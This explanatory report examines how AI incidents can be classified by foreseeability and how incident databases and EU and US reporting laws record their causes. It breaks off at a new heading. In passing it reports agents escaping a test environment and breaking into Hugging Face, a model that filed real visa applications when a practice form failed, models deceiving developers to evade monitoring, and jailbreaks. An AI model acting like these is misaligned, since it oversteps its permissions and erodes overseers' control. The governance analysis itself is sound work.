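# Classifying AI incidents by foreseeability, and what the classification changes about remediation

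## What foreseeability means for an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or someone alleges that it did. Examples include a fatal crash of a car using driver assistance and a chatbot telling a student to die. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) counted 9,001 incidents since 2016 in three public databases. Classifying incidents by foreseeability means sorting them by what the people responsible knew or could have known beforehand, and by what they did about it. Specialists disagree over whether incident reports should include this classification. A report is supposed to help prevent the next incident, and a bug that nobody could have expected seems to call for a different response from a hazard that managers had weighed and accepted.

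The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, defines an AI incident as an event in which "the development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment (Perset and Aranda, *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, 2024). It classifies near misses, which could have caused such harm but did not, separately as "AI hazards". The AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely on news coverage, groups "harms or near-harms" together, according to *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025).

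Most AI incidents involve a developer, which builds the AI system, and a deployer, which puts it to use. (The European Union's AI Act calls the developer a "provider".) One organisation played both roles in almost 45% of the incidents that *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) covers. When the developer and deployer are separate, they may know different things about the system. For example, the developer may have found a weakness during testing that the shop or hospital using the system does not know about.

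### Three classes, two questions

In a *malfunction*, the system behaves in a way its developer did not expect and had no good reason to expect. In a case of *foreseeable but unmitigated risk*, the people responsible knew or could have known of the harm beforehand but did not adequately protect against it. In a *deliberate deployment choice*, the system behaves roughly as the people responsible expected, and they had accepted the harm or the risk of it.

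Regulators use the word "malfunction" more broadly than this classification does. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which explains the Act's duty to report serious incidents, defines a malfunction as any failure to perform as intended or to reach the performance stated in the technical documentation. This definition doesn't depend on whether anyone foresaw the failure. If a developer had repeatedly seen an error in testing, and it left the system short of its documented performance, the Commission would still class it as a malfunction, while a classification by foreseeability would make it an unmitigated risk.

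The classes rest on two separate questions, so they don't form a single scale from bad luck to bad faith. The first question is what people knew, or could have known, before the event. The second is what they decided to do about it. A malfunction involves only the first question, because nobody can decide what to do about a hazard that nobody has reason to suspect. In both unmitigated risks and deliberate choices, the people responsible knew or could have known about the hazard. The incident is a deliberate choice only if somebody decided to accept the hazard, which they must have thought of first. A company can neglect a risk without ever having thought of it.

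A deliberate choice is not necessarily a bad one. Suppose a hospital adopts a diagnostic system that misses one tumour in fifty, where its radiologists miss one in thirty. The hospital knowingly accepts that the system will miss some tumours, so each miss follows from a deliberate deployment choice, but few people would object to that choice. The AI Act allows such choices, since it requires developers of high-risk systems to reduce risks to an acceptable level, which need not be zero. The class therefore records how an incident came about, and whether anyone deserves blame must be judged separately.

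### Three senses of "foreseeable"

Much of the confusion about foreseeability comes from using one word for three different things.

A harm may have been *actually foreseen*, meaning that somebody thought of it beforehand and perhaps wrote it down in an email, a test report or a list of known risks. Whether anyone did is a question of historical fact that documents can often settle. *Operational Agency* (2026) points out that in American lawsuits over defective products, manufacturers' internal risk assessments routinely serve as evidence of which hazards they knew about or could have known about.

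A harm was *foreseeable by a competent developer* if a capable professional with the information available at the time would have expected it, whether or not the actual developer did. Documents alone can't establish this, because someone also has to judge what competence required.

A harm may also have been *foreseeable in kind*. This means that nobody predicted the specific output, user or date, but people in the field knew that this type of system could produce that type of output.

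Negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they cause by carelessness, relies mainly on the competent-person sense. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, courts weigh the "foreseeable" likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of precautions (Open Casebook, *Breach of Duty*). Harm can be foreseeable even if the person who caused it did not foresee it, as the English case *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837) shows. According to *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024), a man built a haystack on the edge of his land, and his neighbour repeatedly told him it was a fire hazard. He replied that he would chance it, and built a chimney through the stack. It caught fire and burned down the neighbour's property. In court he argued that he had not been intelligent enough to see the danger. The court held him to the standard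 of a reasonable person, who would have seen it.

AI developers probably face a higher standard of care than a haystack owner does. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that developers, as experts, likely fall under a different standard from everyday users. It also argues that anyone who sues them could find foreseeability hard to prove, because AI agents may cause harm on their own in ways that are hard to predict.

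What someone actually foresaw still matters. Some legal systems distinguish unconscious negligence, where a person never thinks of the risk, from conscious negligence. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) describes conscious negligence as a state in which the person foresees the harm but believes, or almost hopes, that it will not happen. Both kinds leave risks unmitigated. Conscious negligence is close to a deliberate choice, but the person hopes to avoid the harm rather than accepting it.

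*United Novelty Co. v. Daniels* (1949), which Rane also recounts, is a famous case on foreseeability in kind. A young man was cleaning a company's coin-operated machine with gasoline in a room with a lit gas heater. A rat ran out of the machine with its fur soaked, caught fire at the heater and ran back into the machine, which exploded. The court held the company liable even though nobody could have foreseen the rat, because an explosion is the kind of accident to expect from gasoline near a flame.

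Rane applies the same reasoning to AI. If certain models are known to behave erratically, then erratic behaviour is a foreseeable risk, and the exact form it takes should not matter. This is a strong argument, but it makes incidents hard to classify, because whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends on how broadly it is described. If the description is as broad as "the model gave a wrong answer", every AI incident is foreseeable and the malfunction class is empty, but if it is narrow enough, no incident is foreseeable.

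A broad description of risk can cover many incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues sorted 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US securities regulator into 24 types of risk, and found that the company had already disclosed the matching type to investors in 44.8% of cases. The chatbot that told a student to die was Google's Gemini, and filings by Google's parent company, Alphabet, had disclosed the matching type of risk before it happened. The incident was therefore foreseeable in kind, but only in a weak sense. Almost half of the valid matches that the researchers checked rested on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Such a sentence shows that the company's lawyers had heard of the problem, but not that an engineer had reason to expect the failure that occurred.

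The flaming rat case supports only a narrow conclusion, because the company had already been careless before the rat appeared. Zipursky (2009), writing on the Restatement, distinguishes three questions in a negligence case where foreseeability matters: whether the defendant owed a duty of care, whether the defendant breached it, and whether the harm is connected closely enough to the breach (proximate cause). The rat case concerns proximate cause. It shows that an odd sequence of events does not excuse a careless act, but it does not settle whether an act was careless. The useful question for classifying incidents is therefore whether a competent developer would have expected this kind of harm *given the protections in place*.

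Foreseeability also changes over time. Och (2026), in *Negligence & AI*, notes that courts may find a harm foreseeable that was unforeseeable a year earlier. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, argues that a failure becomes a known risk for every developer once it has appeared often enough in an incident database. Anyone classifying an incident therefore has to work out what people could have known on the day of the decision, while guarding against hindsight bias, the tendency to find an event more predictable after learning that it happened.

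### Reasonably foreseeable misuse

European product-safety law has long required makers of machinery to plan for people using their products in unintended ways. The AI Act applies the same idea. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems. For example, a busy doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without checking it is misusing the tool, and that misuse is easy to predict. Developers of high-risk systems have to assess such misuse and address it through design, limits on use, or at least warnings. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that these duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems.

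The Act's definition depends on a system's intended purpose, which the preceding paragraph of the same article defines as the use the provider intends, as expressed in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. That answers the complaint in White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) that the definition doesn't settle whose intention counts. The harder problem is that the Act sets no threshold for which human behaviour a provider should foresee. For example, if a user jailbreaks a model by tricking it into ignoring its safety rules, the developer might argue that the user caused the harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* would allow that defence only for sophisticated jailbreaks, since otherwise a developer could build weak safeguards and blame anyone who got past them.

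### One harm, three histories

In an invented example, an online pharmacy builds and runs a chatbot for questions about deliveries and refunds. A software filter catches medical questions and passes them to a pharmacist. A father asks the chatbot how much of a certain brand of painkiller to give his feverish two-year-old. The chatbot replies with an adult dose. He follows the advice, and the child spends four days in hospital.

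In one version, a routine update the week before had introduced an error that made the filter check one message twice and skip the other when two arrived at the same instant. The pharmacy had tested the filter on thousands of medical questions before launch and again after the update. The incident is a malfunction because, despite this testing, nobody at the pharmacy or elsewhere had seen the error before.

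In another, the filter recognises only the generic names of drugs. In March a tester noticed that questions using brand names got through and filed a warning, but it went to the queue of a team that no longer existed. Nobody decided to accept the risk or removed it. This is a foreseeable but unmitigated risk, and it would be one even if the tester had never run that test, because a competent developer would have tried brand names.

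In the last version, the filter works well, but it sends one conversation in five to a pharmacist, so customers give up waiting and usage is disappointing. Managers then make a deliberate deployment choice and switch the filter off to raise usage. The memo they approve mentions that the chatbot will sometimes get medical questions wrong.

The versions differ in whether anyone had reason to expect the filter to fail, and whether anyone chose to do without it. The father's question, the chatbot's answer and the injury are the same each time, so a reader could not tell from the chat log alone which version had occurred. Foreseeability in kind doesn't separate the versions either, because the pharmacy expected dangerous medical advice in all of them, which is why it built a filter. Nor could the pharmacy plead misuse. A question about doses is outside the purpose of a delivery chatbot, but a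 pharmacy should expect its customers to ask about medicine.

### Four levels of remediation

Remediation is everything an organisation does after an incident to repair the harm and prevent a repeat. It can happen at four levels, and an organisation may act at only one of them.

1. Redress for the people harmed. The pharmacy pays the family compensation and contacts other customers who received medical advice. Meta's $650 million settlement over face recognition in Illinois is a real case.
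2. A technical fix. Engineers correct the update, add brand names to the filter or switch it back on. Cruise, a driverless-car company, recalled the software of all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023.
3. A change of safeguards or testing. The pharmacy adds a second, independent filter, or tests the first one under heavy traffic. Snap added safeguards to its chatbot, My AI.
4. A change in how the organisation makes decisions. An open safety warning now blocks a release, or managers with usage targets can no longer remove a safeguard on their own authority.

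The real cases come from Allmendinger and colleagues, and none of them clearly reaches the fourth level. Meta's settlement won court approval in early 2021, and that November the company stopped using face recognition on Facebook, but withdrawing one product need not change how the company decides about the next.

In the invented case, a technical fix would stop the immediate danger in every version. But if managers had removed the filter, they could remove it again next quarter after it was restored. If real incidents follow that pattern, anyone using an incident report to prevent a repeat would want to know whether the harm was a malfunction, an unmitigated risk or a deliberate choice. Some specialists conclude that the pharmacy's report should state which it was. Others would keep fault out of the report altogether, because the tester and the managers may stop talking once their words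 can convict them. Still others would have investigators collect the facts first and leave the judgement to a separate process.

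## What incident databases and reporting laws record about cause

The main incident databases and the European and American reporting rules have no category for foreseeable but unmitigated risk. Several record related facts, such as whether anyone intended the harm or which technical fault caused it. Readers can easily mistake these records for evidence about foreseeability, and some of the numbers are badly misleading when read that way.

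### Intent in the CSETv0 scheme

The field closest to foreseeability is "probable level of intent" in CSETv0, an early labelling scheme for the AI Incident Database. Two annotators from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, independently read each incident and chose a value for this field. The database's *CSETv0* page lists 72 incidents as "accident", 24 as "unclear" and 4 as "deliberate or expected".

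An incident is "deliberate or expected" if the system very probably did roughly what at least one person or entity responsible for it expected. It is an "accident" if the harm very probably arose because the system acted unexpectedly. Both definitions depend on what people actually expected, not on what a competent developer would have expected.

The two values don't separate unmitigated risks from other incidents, because an unmitigated risk can fall under either one. In the earlier online pharmacy example, the unforeseeable bug in the update would be an accident, and the managers' decision to switch the filter off would be deliberate or expected. The filter's failure to catch brand names would also be deliberate or expected if the tester who filed the unread warning counts as one of the people responsible for the system. It would be an accident if the tester doesn't count, or if nobody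 had ever run the test.

So the 72 accidents are not 72 malfunctions. Some of them may be plain neglect.

There is another reason to be careful with the figure. The annotators chose "unclear" 24 times when recording intent, but 44 times when recording whether an incident had caused harm or was a near miss, even though news stories probably reveal less about what a company's staff had expected than about whether anyone was harmed. Perhaps the annotators chose "accident" by default when a system did something embarrassing and no evidence of a plan had emerged. The count of four deliberate cases is also probably too low, since journalists seldom obtain memos in which managers accept a risk.

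CSETv0 has a separate field for causes within the AI system. Annotators chose "specification" for 45 incidents, meaning that the system's behaviour did not match what its designer or operator wanted. They chose "robustness" for 35, where changes in the system's surroundings or inputs made it unsafe, and "assurance" for 16, where people could not adequately monitor or control it. Another 22 were unclear, and some incidents have more than one label. A robustness failure can be a surprise or a weakness that engineers had discussed for a year, so this field, like the one on intent, doesn't show whether anyone foresaw the failure.

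### Intent in the MIT scheme

The same database has a second set of labels, from a scheme that MIT researchers designed for their AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks described in the literature. In July 2026, the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page listed 560 incidents as "unintentional", 416 as "intentional" and 12 as "other". The intentional share, 42%, is about ten times the share labelled deliberate or expected under CSETv0.

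Under the MIT definition, a risk is intentional if it occurs as the expected outcome of pursuing a goal, whether the developer's or someone else's, so the difference doesn't mean that developers have become more ruthless. The page lists 283 incidents under malicious actors and misuse, 193 of them under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. If all 283 are labeled "intentional", they make up 68% of the intentional total.

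Suppose a criminal clones a woman's voice and uses it to get money out of her father. The harm is labeled intentional because the criminal wanted it. The label is the same whether the company that sells the voice-cloning tool built strong safeguards that the criminal got past, never thought about fraud, or expected fraud and launched anyway. A classification by foreseeability would record these differences.

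The scheme also assigns each incident a main cause, which is AI in 699 cases, a human in 281 and something else in 8. At least 127 of the 416 intentional incidents must therefore have AI as the main cause. The definition gives the example of an AI programmed to deceive or to show bias, which could explain some of these. But the labels "AI" and "intentional" together don't show whether the goal was the programmer's, the user's or, in some sense, the system's own.

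The definition is also hard to apply to deployment decisions. The pharmacy's managers wanted more people to use the chatbot and expected it to give some wrong medical answers. Those answers were an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, which would make the injury intentional. But the scheme also describes unintentional risks as "unintended consequences", and nobody at the pharmacy wanted a child to end up in hospital, so two sensible annotators could easily classify the injury differently.

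A language model assigns these labels. MIT, which runs its own AI Incident Tracker on the same reports, says the model agrees with expert consensus about as much as two independent experts agree with each other. It warns that the reports vary in quality and that users should treat patterns in the data as indicative. By November 2026 the tracker showed about half of all incidents as intentional, and the most common purpose of the AI systems involved was generating deepfake videos. The "intentional" share largely measures how often criminals and propagandists use AI and how often somebody reports it.

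### Design and technical failure

CSET later replaced its first scheme with CSETv1, whose field on intentional harm records whether somebody designed the system to do harm. A system built to pick military targets might qualify, but a chatbot whose makers knew that it gave dangerous advice would not. The question is clearer than the one in CSETv0 but less closely related to foreseeability, because accepting a risk is different from building a product to cause injury.

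CSETv1 is stricter about what counts as an AI harm. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, an entity must have experienced a harm that can be "directly linked" to the behaviour of an AI system. The charts also separate tests by developers from tests by users, and controlled conditions from real ones. They cover fields such as the sector and the system's degree of autonomy, but not the field on intentional harm.

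Under the Goals, Methods and Failures scheme, expert annotators record what each system was for, how its makers built it, and which technical failures could explain the harm. *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, by Pittaras and McGregor, describes what annotators do when news reports contain few technical details. They look up earlier incidents involving systems with the same purpose, find out which technologies those systems used, and infer the likely failures from those technologies and expert knowledge.

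Every label in the scheme is either "known" or "potential". These words describe the annotator's confidence, not what the developer knew. A "known" failure is one that the annotator is nearly certain applies to the incident, and a "potential" one is more likely than not to apply. In the first 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time, specialists marked 48.68% of the labels "known" and 51.32% "potential". They found an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident, so incidents with a single cause are probably rare.

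In one of Pittaras and McGregor's examples, Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him by mistake. The annotators listed biased and limited training data as failure causes. The news reports they worked from also mentioned that machine translation has particular trouble with Arabic and that errors occurred regularly. That is fairly good evidence that this kind of harm was foreseeable, but the labeling scheme has no way to record it.

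Pittaras and McGregor began with the perspectives of machine-learning engineers and planned to add organisational ones later. Once suitable labels existed, their annotators needed only three to five minutes per incident, but finding out who had warned whom about Arabic would have taken longer.

### Why unmitigated risk has no category

None of these schemes would record the history of the pharmacy's second version, in which the filter missed brand names. Under CSETv0 it would be an accident or an expected event, depending on how one regards the tester. Under the MIT scheme it would probably be unintentional, and under CSETv1 it would be a harm the system was not designed to cause. An expert using Goals, Methods and Failures could describe the filter's weakness precisely and mark it "known", even if the pharmacy had not known about it beforehand.

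The people who built these schemes had other purposes, so it would be unfair to call this a design error. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) divides existing schemes into those that explain why an incident occurred and those that describe the harm. According to the paper, the two kinds don't conflict, because a database can use several schemes at once. The AI Incident Database already does so, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, although nobody has applied any one scheme to the whole collection. A database could therefore add a field for foreseeability without giup up any existing label, but getting the necessary evidence about what developers knew would be much harder.

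In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) classify harms by trend and leave out cause. They estimate how many people or conversations a type of harm could affect, and whether the rate of harm relative to that exposure is rising or falling. For example, a harm is "escalating" if it is becoming more frequent per use while use holds steady or grows. In their interviews, people who work on AI risk consistently wanted to know which harms were increasing. A regulator can act on that information without knowing whether any particular company was careless, but it would need other information to decide what the company should change.

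Their case study also shows that the number of database entries can be a poor measure of the amount of harm. They searched for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The twelve covered between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations, because a few entries described harm on a large scale. The 72 accidents of CSETv0 and the 416 intentional incidents of the MIT scheme are also counts of entries, so neither measures what share of all harm was accidental or intended.

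### What triggers a legal report

Companies that report an incident to a government can consult test results and emails that no journalist has seen, so reporting rules could fill much of the gap. Whether they do depends on which events companies must report and what information each report must include.

The table below draws on comparisons by Sidhu and colleagues and in Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026). It also includes the terms of *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies responsible for technical standards (NIST), signals intelligence (NSA) and cybersecurity (CISA).

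| Rule | What triggers a report | Near misses | Deadline | Account of cause and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD framework (2025) | Harm resulting from an AI system's development, use or malfunction | Separate category ("hazards") | Voluntary | Direct cause or contributing factor; kind of cause; failures of data, model or system |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | No | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | What went wrong and the likely cause; root causes in the final report |
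| EU AI Act, Article 55 (most powerful general-purpose models) | Same as Article 73; non-binding guidance adds cybersecurity breaches | No | "Without undue delay" | Relevant information and possible corrective measures |
| California, SB 53 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Only certain deception by a model | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Short description |
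| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Same as California | Same as California | 72 hours | Short description |
| US federal practices (October 2026) | Significant uninstructed action by an AI agent that compromises its operator's controls | Yes | Voluntary | Root-cause analysis, after-action report, stronger controls before restart |

In practice, cause hardly affects whether an event counts under the OECD and EU definitions, though both mention malfunction. The OECD definition also lists "development" and "use", so it includes harm from a system that works exactly as planned. All three versions of the pharmacy case would be incidents. The EU definition covers any "incident or malfunctioning" that directly or indirectly leads to one of the listed harms. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague, which annoys industry. But a company doesn't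 have to decide whether it foresaw a harm before deciding whether to report it.

A reporting trigger that doesn't depend on foreseeability is sensible, because otherwise a company could avoid reporting by concluding that its own incident had been unforeseeable.

The timing of the EU rules is less clear. The European Commission consulted on draft guidance and a reporting template for Article 73 from 26 September to 7 November 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). At the time, the accounting network RSM expected the reporting duty to apply from August 2026. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so postponing the main duties to December 2027 probably leaves it with little to apply to before then. In mid-2026 Sidhu and colleagues still described the Commission's templates as drafts.

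Article 55 covers a small group of companies that build the most powerful general-purpose models. Many of them have signed a code of practice that sets more precise deadlines. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, companies have five days to report cybersecurity breaches and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, but there is no clear deadline when a model behaves in unintended ways without measurable harm. Even well-known cases can be hard to classify. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argued in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required a report, while Fischer and Presta considered this unclear.

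Outside the EU, few companies have a legal duty to report AI incidents as such. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) names China as the only jurisdiction besides the EU with a reporting mandate for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. In the United States, the duties come mostly from the states.

### American rules and the developer's expectations

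California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, to report four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve harm: death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

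This last category has an exception for deception that occurs in a test designed to bring it out. This is the closest the California law comes to considering what a developer expected, since a company running such a test is looking for deception. But the exception depends on the purpose of the test, not on whether the company had seen the behaviour before. If a model deceives its developer during ordinary work, the duty to report is the same whether or not earlier tests had predicted the deception.

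New York originally tied its RAISE Act to much larger harms, such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or a billion dollars in damage. The final version uses California's definition instead. Fischer and Presta report that an Illinois law, SB 315, uses essentially the same definition, and that both laws take effect at the beginning of 2027. They conclude that none of the recent cases of AI agents breaking out of their test environments has clearly met this definition.

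No federal statute fills the gap. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no general duty on American developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Public companies must tell investors about a material cybersecurity incident within four business days. They must describe its nature, scope, timing and likely impact, but need not give its cause.

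The federal practices of October 2026 are voluntary but cover much more. They concern "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator has set. An event can qualify even if it harms no outsiders. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them, its actions count as instructed, so the event is not primarily a control incident.

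*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case in which Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice form failed to load, the model found the real one on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. Nobody died and nothing of value was lost, so neither SB 53 nor the EU's list of serious harms seems to cover the episode, but it looks like a control incident under the federal practices.

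The word "uninstructed" distinguishes a rogue action from an attack, but it doesn't indicate whether the action was a surprise or a known risk. The visa applications would be a control incident whether or not Anthropic had reason to expect that a model would look for another form.

The practices use the word "foreseeable" in defining a "control near-miss", an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". The word refers to the worse event that might have followed. The definition does not cover whether the developer could have foreseen the near-miss itself.

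NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to build their security controls "with the expectation that SI agents will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the government's term for advanced AI.) This may matter to anyone classifying an incident, because a company that leaves a vulnerability in a test environment can no longer plausibly say that a competent developer would not have expected an agent to exploit it. The advice isn't legally binding, but it is good evidence of what people in the field knew by October 2026.

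NIST has also been working on broader incident guidance, and its bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) distinguishes attacks on AI systems from harms due to "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". These categories describe how the harm came about, as do the six mechanisms of harm in a 2025 CSET report on mandatory reporting. NIST's categories don't show whether the harm was foreseeable. A malfunction could be a known defect, and a developer may have predicted the misuse years earlier.

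### What companies have to say about prior knowledge

Rules differ widely on how much explanation an incident report should contain. Sidhu and colleagues trace this to disagreement about what reports are for. A few lines are enough if the report only has to alert an authority to something worth investigating, but a report that researchers are meant to learn from directly needs a proper analysis of causes.

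The Commission's template favours a short account at first, with open questions about what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves definitive root causes to the final report. Sidhu and colleagues worry that open questions with little guidance may produce uninformative answers unless a formal investigation follows. For example, a company could truthfully write "the filter failed" in all three versions of the pharmacy case.

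The OECD framework requires more analysis from the start. Reporters say whether the AI system was the direct cause or a contributing factor, and they can choose specific causes such as overreliance, intentional misuse and human error. These options all describe what people did with the system. If a doctor relies too heavily on an AI diagnosis, the reporter can tick "overreliance", but that doesn't show whether the developer had expected this and warned doctors about it. Sidhu and colleagues compared the OECD, Commission and CSET templates in some detail and mention no question about what the developer knew beforehand.

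The EU code of practice for general-purpose models comes closer to recording foreseeability than the templates do. It calls for a root-cause analysis and any patterns in the company's earlier monitoring that may relate to the incident, including data on near misses. An honest report would often show that there had been warnings. Readers would still have to decide whether those warnings made the harm foreseeable, and the code has no heading requiring the company to say who saw the warnings and what those people decided.

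California's SB 53 requires a report to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain statement of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. New York's act, as the legislature first passed it, required the first three. Neither list includes the cause, earlier warnings or the planned repair, although a company may volunteer them.

EU law is firmer about planned repairs. Article 55 requires developers to report "possible corrective measures" along with the incident, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which is a much weaker assurance than the safe harbours some specialists want. A corrective measure may be a patch or a change in who can approve a release. An official who doesn't know whether the hazard was already familiar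 has little basis for judging which would be enough.

The federal practices rely on internal company investigations. According to Hoefer, they call for tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agents did, a root-cause analysis and an after-action report. A good root-cause analysis would probably uncover the tester's unread warning at the pharmacy, but a narrow one could stop at the list of drug names and recommend adding brand names.

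Sidhu and colleagues propose a reporting template that comes closer than any of the other forms to recording unmitigated risk. It has a field for "any known limitations, safeguards, or mitigations relevant to the incident", and its suspected contributing factors include organisational context and gaps in governance. The pharmacy could enter that its filter recognised only generic names. But the field has no place for a date, so a limitation the pharmacy discovered while investigating the accident would look the same as one it had known about since March. Adding the date on which somebody first noticed the limitation, and what they did next, would fix most of this.

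They also want companies to preserve the documents needed to check such an entry, including registers of assumed risks and records of changes to safeguards and of how staff approve a release or pass on a concern.

Even a perfect reporting form would help outside researchers only if someone published the answers. Mengesha and colleagues point out that EU reports go to different authorities, none of which has a mandate to combine them or share them with the public, and that the California and New York laws don't require public disclosure. For now, developers hold most of the best evidence of what they knew, and the public databases that could classify incidents by foreseeability are limited to what journalists, courts and the companies choose to reveal.

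## The case for recording whether an incident was foreseeable

There are two main arguments for recording foreseeability. The first is that people who don't know whether an incident was a malfunction, an unmitigated risk or a deliberate choice are likely to pick the wrong repair. The second is that a report without this information can make a deliberate choice look like an accident.

### Different histories need different repairs

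A technical fix stops the immediate danger in every version of the online pharmacy case, but each version requires a different measure to prevent the next injury.

After the update error, the pharmacy mainly needs better detection. Nobody ignored a warning or knowingly took a risk, so there is no bad habit to correct. Engineers should patch the error and monitor the live filter, so that a skipped message sets off an alarm within minutes.

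The pharmacy could add the brand names the filter missed in an afternoon. But the tester's warning ended up in an abandoned queue, which may contain other warnings. Somebody has to read them, and every future warning needs a named person who must answer it.

The software and the warning system were both working when managers switched the filter off. Restoring the filter won't change the managers' usage targets or their authority to remove a safeguard. The pharmacy could change the targets, or require that somebody whose bonus doesn't depend on usage approve the removal of any safeguard. If it does neither, a regulator could fine it for switching the filter off.

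If the incident report gives only "malfunction" as the cause, its readers will probably ask only for a patch. A patch would be about right for the update error, but it would leave the main problem in place in the other two versions. Other companies would also learn less. A rival pharmacy with different software couldn't use the patch, but it could check whether its own safety warnings go to a dead queue.

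This is an argument about what companies should do, and whether they actually repair different kinds of incident differently is an empirical question.

### CSET's six mechanisms of harm

Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, similarly argues from real cases that no single approach will prevent all AI harm, because harm comes about in several different ways. Hoffmann studied the chain of events from deployment to harm in more than 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which CSET had already annotated, and found six recurring mechanisms.

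| Mechanism | How the harm arises | Example | Proposed mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | A developer builds a system to do harm | Apps that turn photos of real people into fake nudes | Bans on unacceptable uses; for military and police systems, clear limits, assigned responsibility and independent oversight |
| Misuse | A user does harm with a system against its developer's intentions | Forum users faking celebrities' voices to spread hate | Limits on outputs, restricted release of very capable models, and red-teaming (trying to provoke misuse in order to find weaknesses) |
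| Attack | An attacker makes the system misbehave | Prompts that get a chatbot past its safety rules | Backup protections, on the assumption that attackers will compromise parts of the system |
| AI failure | The system makes errors, malfunctions, gets worse or produces biased output | An Arkansas algorithm that wrongly cut disabled people's hours of home care | Better testing and standards; a way to complain and get a human review |
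| Failure of human oversight | The people supervising a system don't catch its errors or can't overrule it | Reviewers who accepted a voice-recognition system's mass accusations of cheating | Interfaces and workplaces that make it practical to overrule the system; research on cognitive bias |
| Integration harm | A working system does harm because it doesn't suit its setting | Starbucks scheduling software that gave staff erratic hours at short notice | Impact assessments before deployment, including consultation with the people affected |

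The original incidents were not a random sample, and the database had grown by more than half since the work began in 2023. Hoffmann therefore checked the six mechanisms against 200 randomly chosen incidents. AI failure was by far the most common, with 89 incidents. Forty-eight incidents could have been either harm by design or misuse, because outsiders couldn't tell whether somebody had built a harmful model or misused an ordinary one. The counts don't add up to 200 because one incident can involve several mechanisms. Most incidents came from the unintentional mechanisms, the last three in the table. However, journalists prefer striking stories, so the sample probably has too few of the less striking cases, such as bad scheduling software.

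The mitigations are proposals that Hoffmann didn't test. Some come with warnings. For example, explaining an AI system's output to its human supervisor is meant to prevent blind trust, but in some studies it made cognitive biases worse. Still, it is hard to disagree with the main point, since better security doesn't help a barista whose shifts change every week.

But knowing the mechanism is not enough to choose a repair. All three versions of the pharmacy case would probably count as AI failures, because the chatbot gave a wrong dose each time. More testing would help with the update error and the missing brand names, but it would not help where managers already expected wrong answers.

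Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive. The algorithm mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and miscalculated the hours of more than 19% of the people in the programme. From a record of these errors alone, the case would look like a bug that needs a patch. The record would be missing the fact that people had been complaining about the algorithm's decisions all along, and that neither the state agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit made them inspect the software. The errors may have begun as a malfunction, but they became an unmitigated risk once complaints were piling up. A patch would correct the calculation without making the agency any better at listening to complaints.

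Hoffmann describes AI failures as generally unexpected by the developer, deployer and user. Yet the study's appendix concludes from the 89 cases that organisations continue to deploy AI for purposes it can't yet reliably serve. If so, a competent developer could have expected many of these failures.

### How neglect came to count as unintentional

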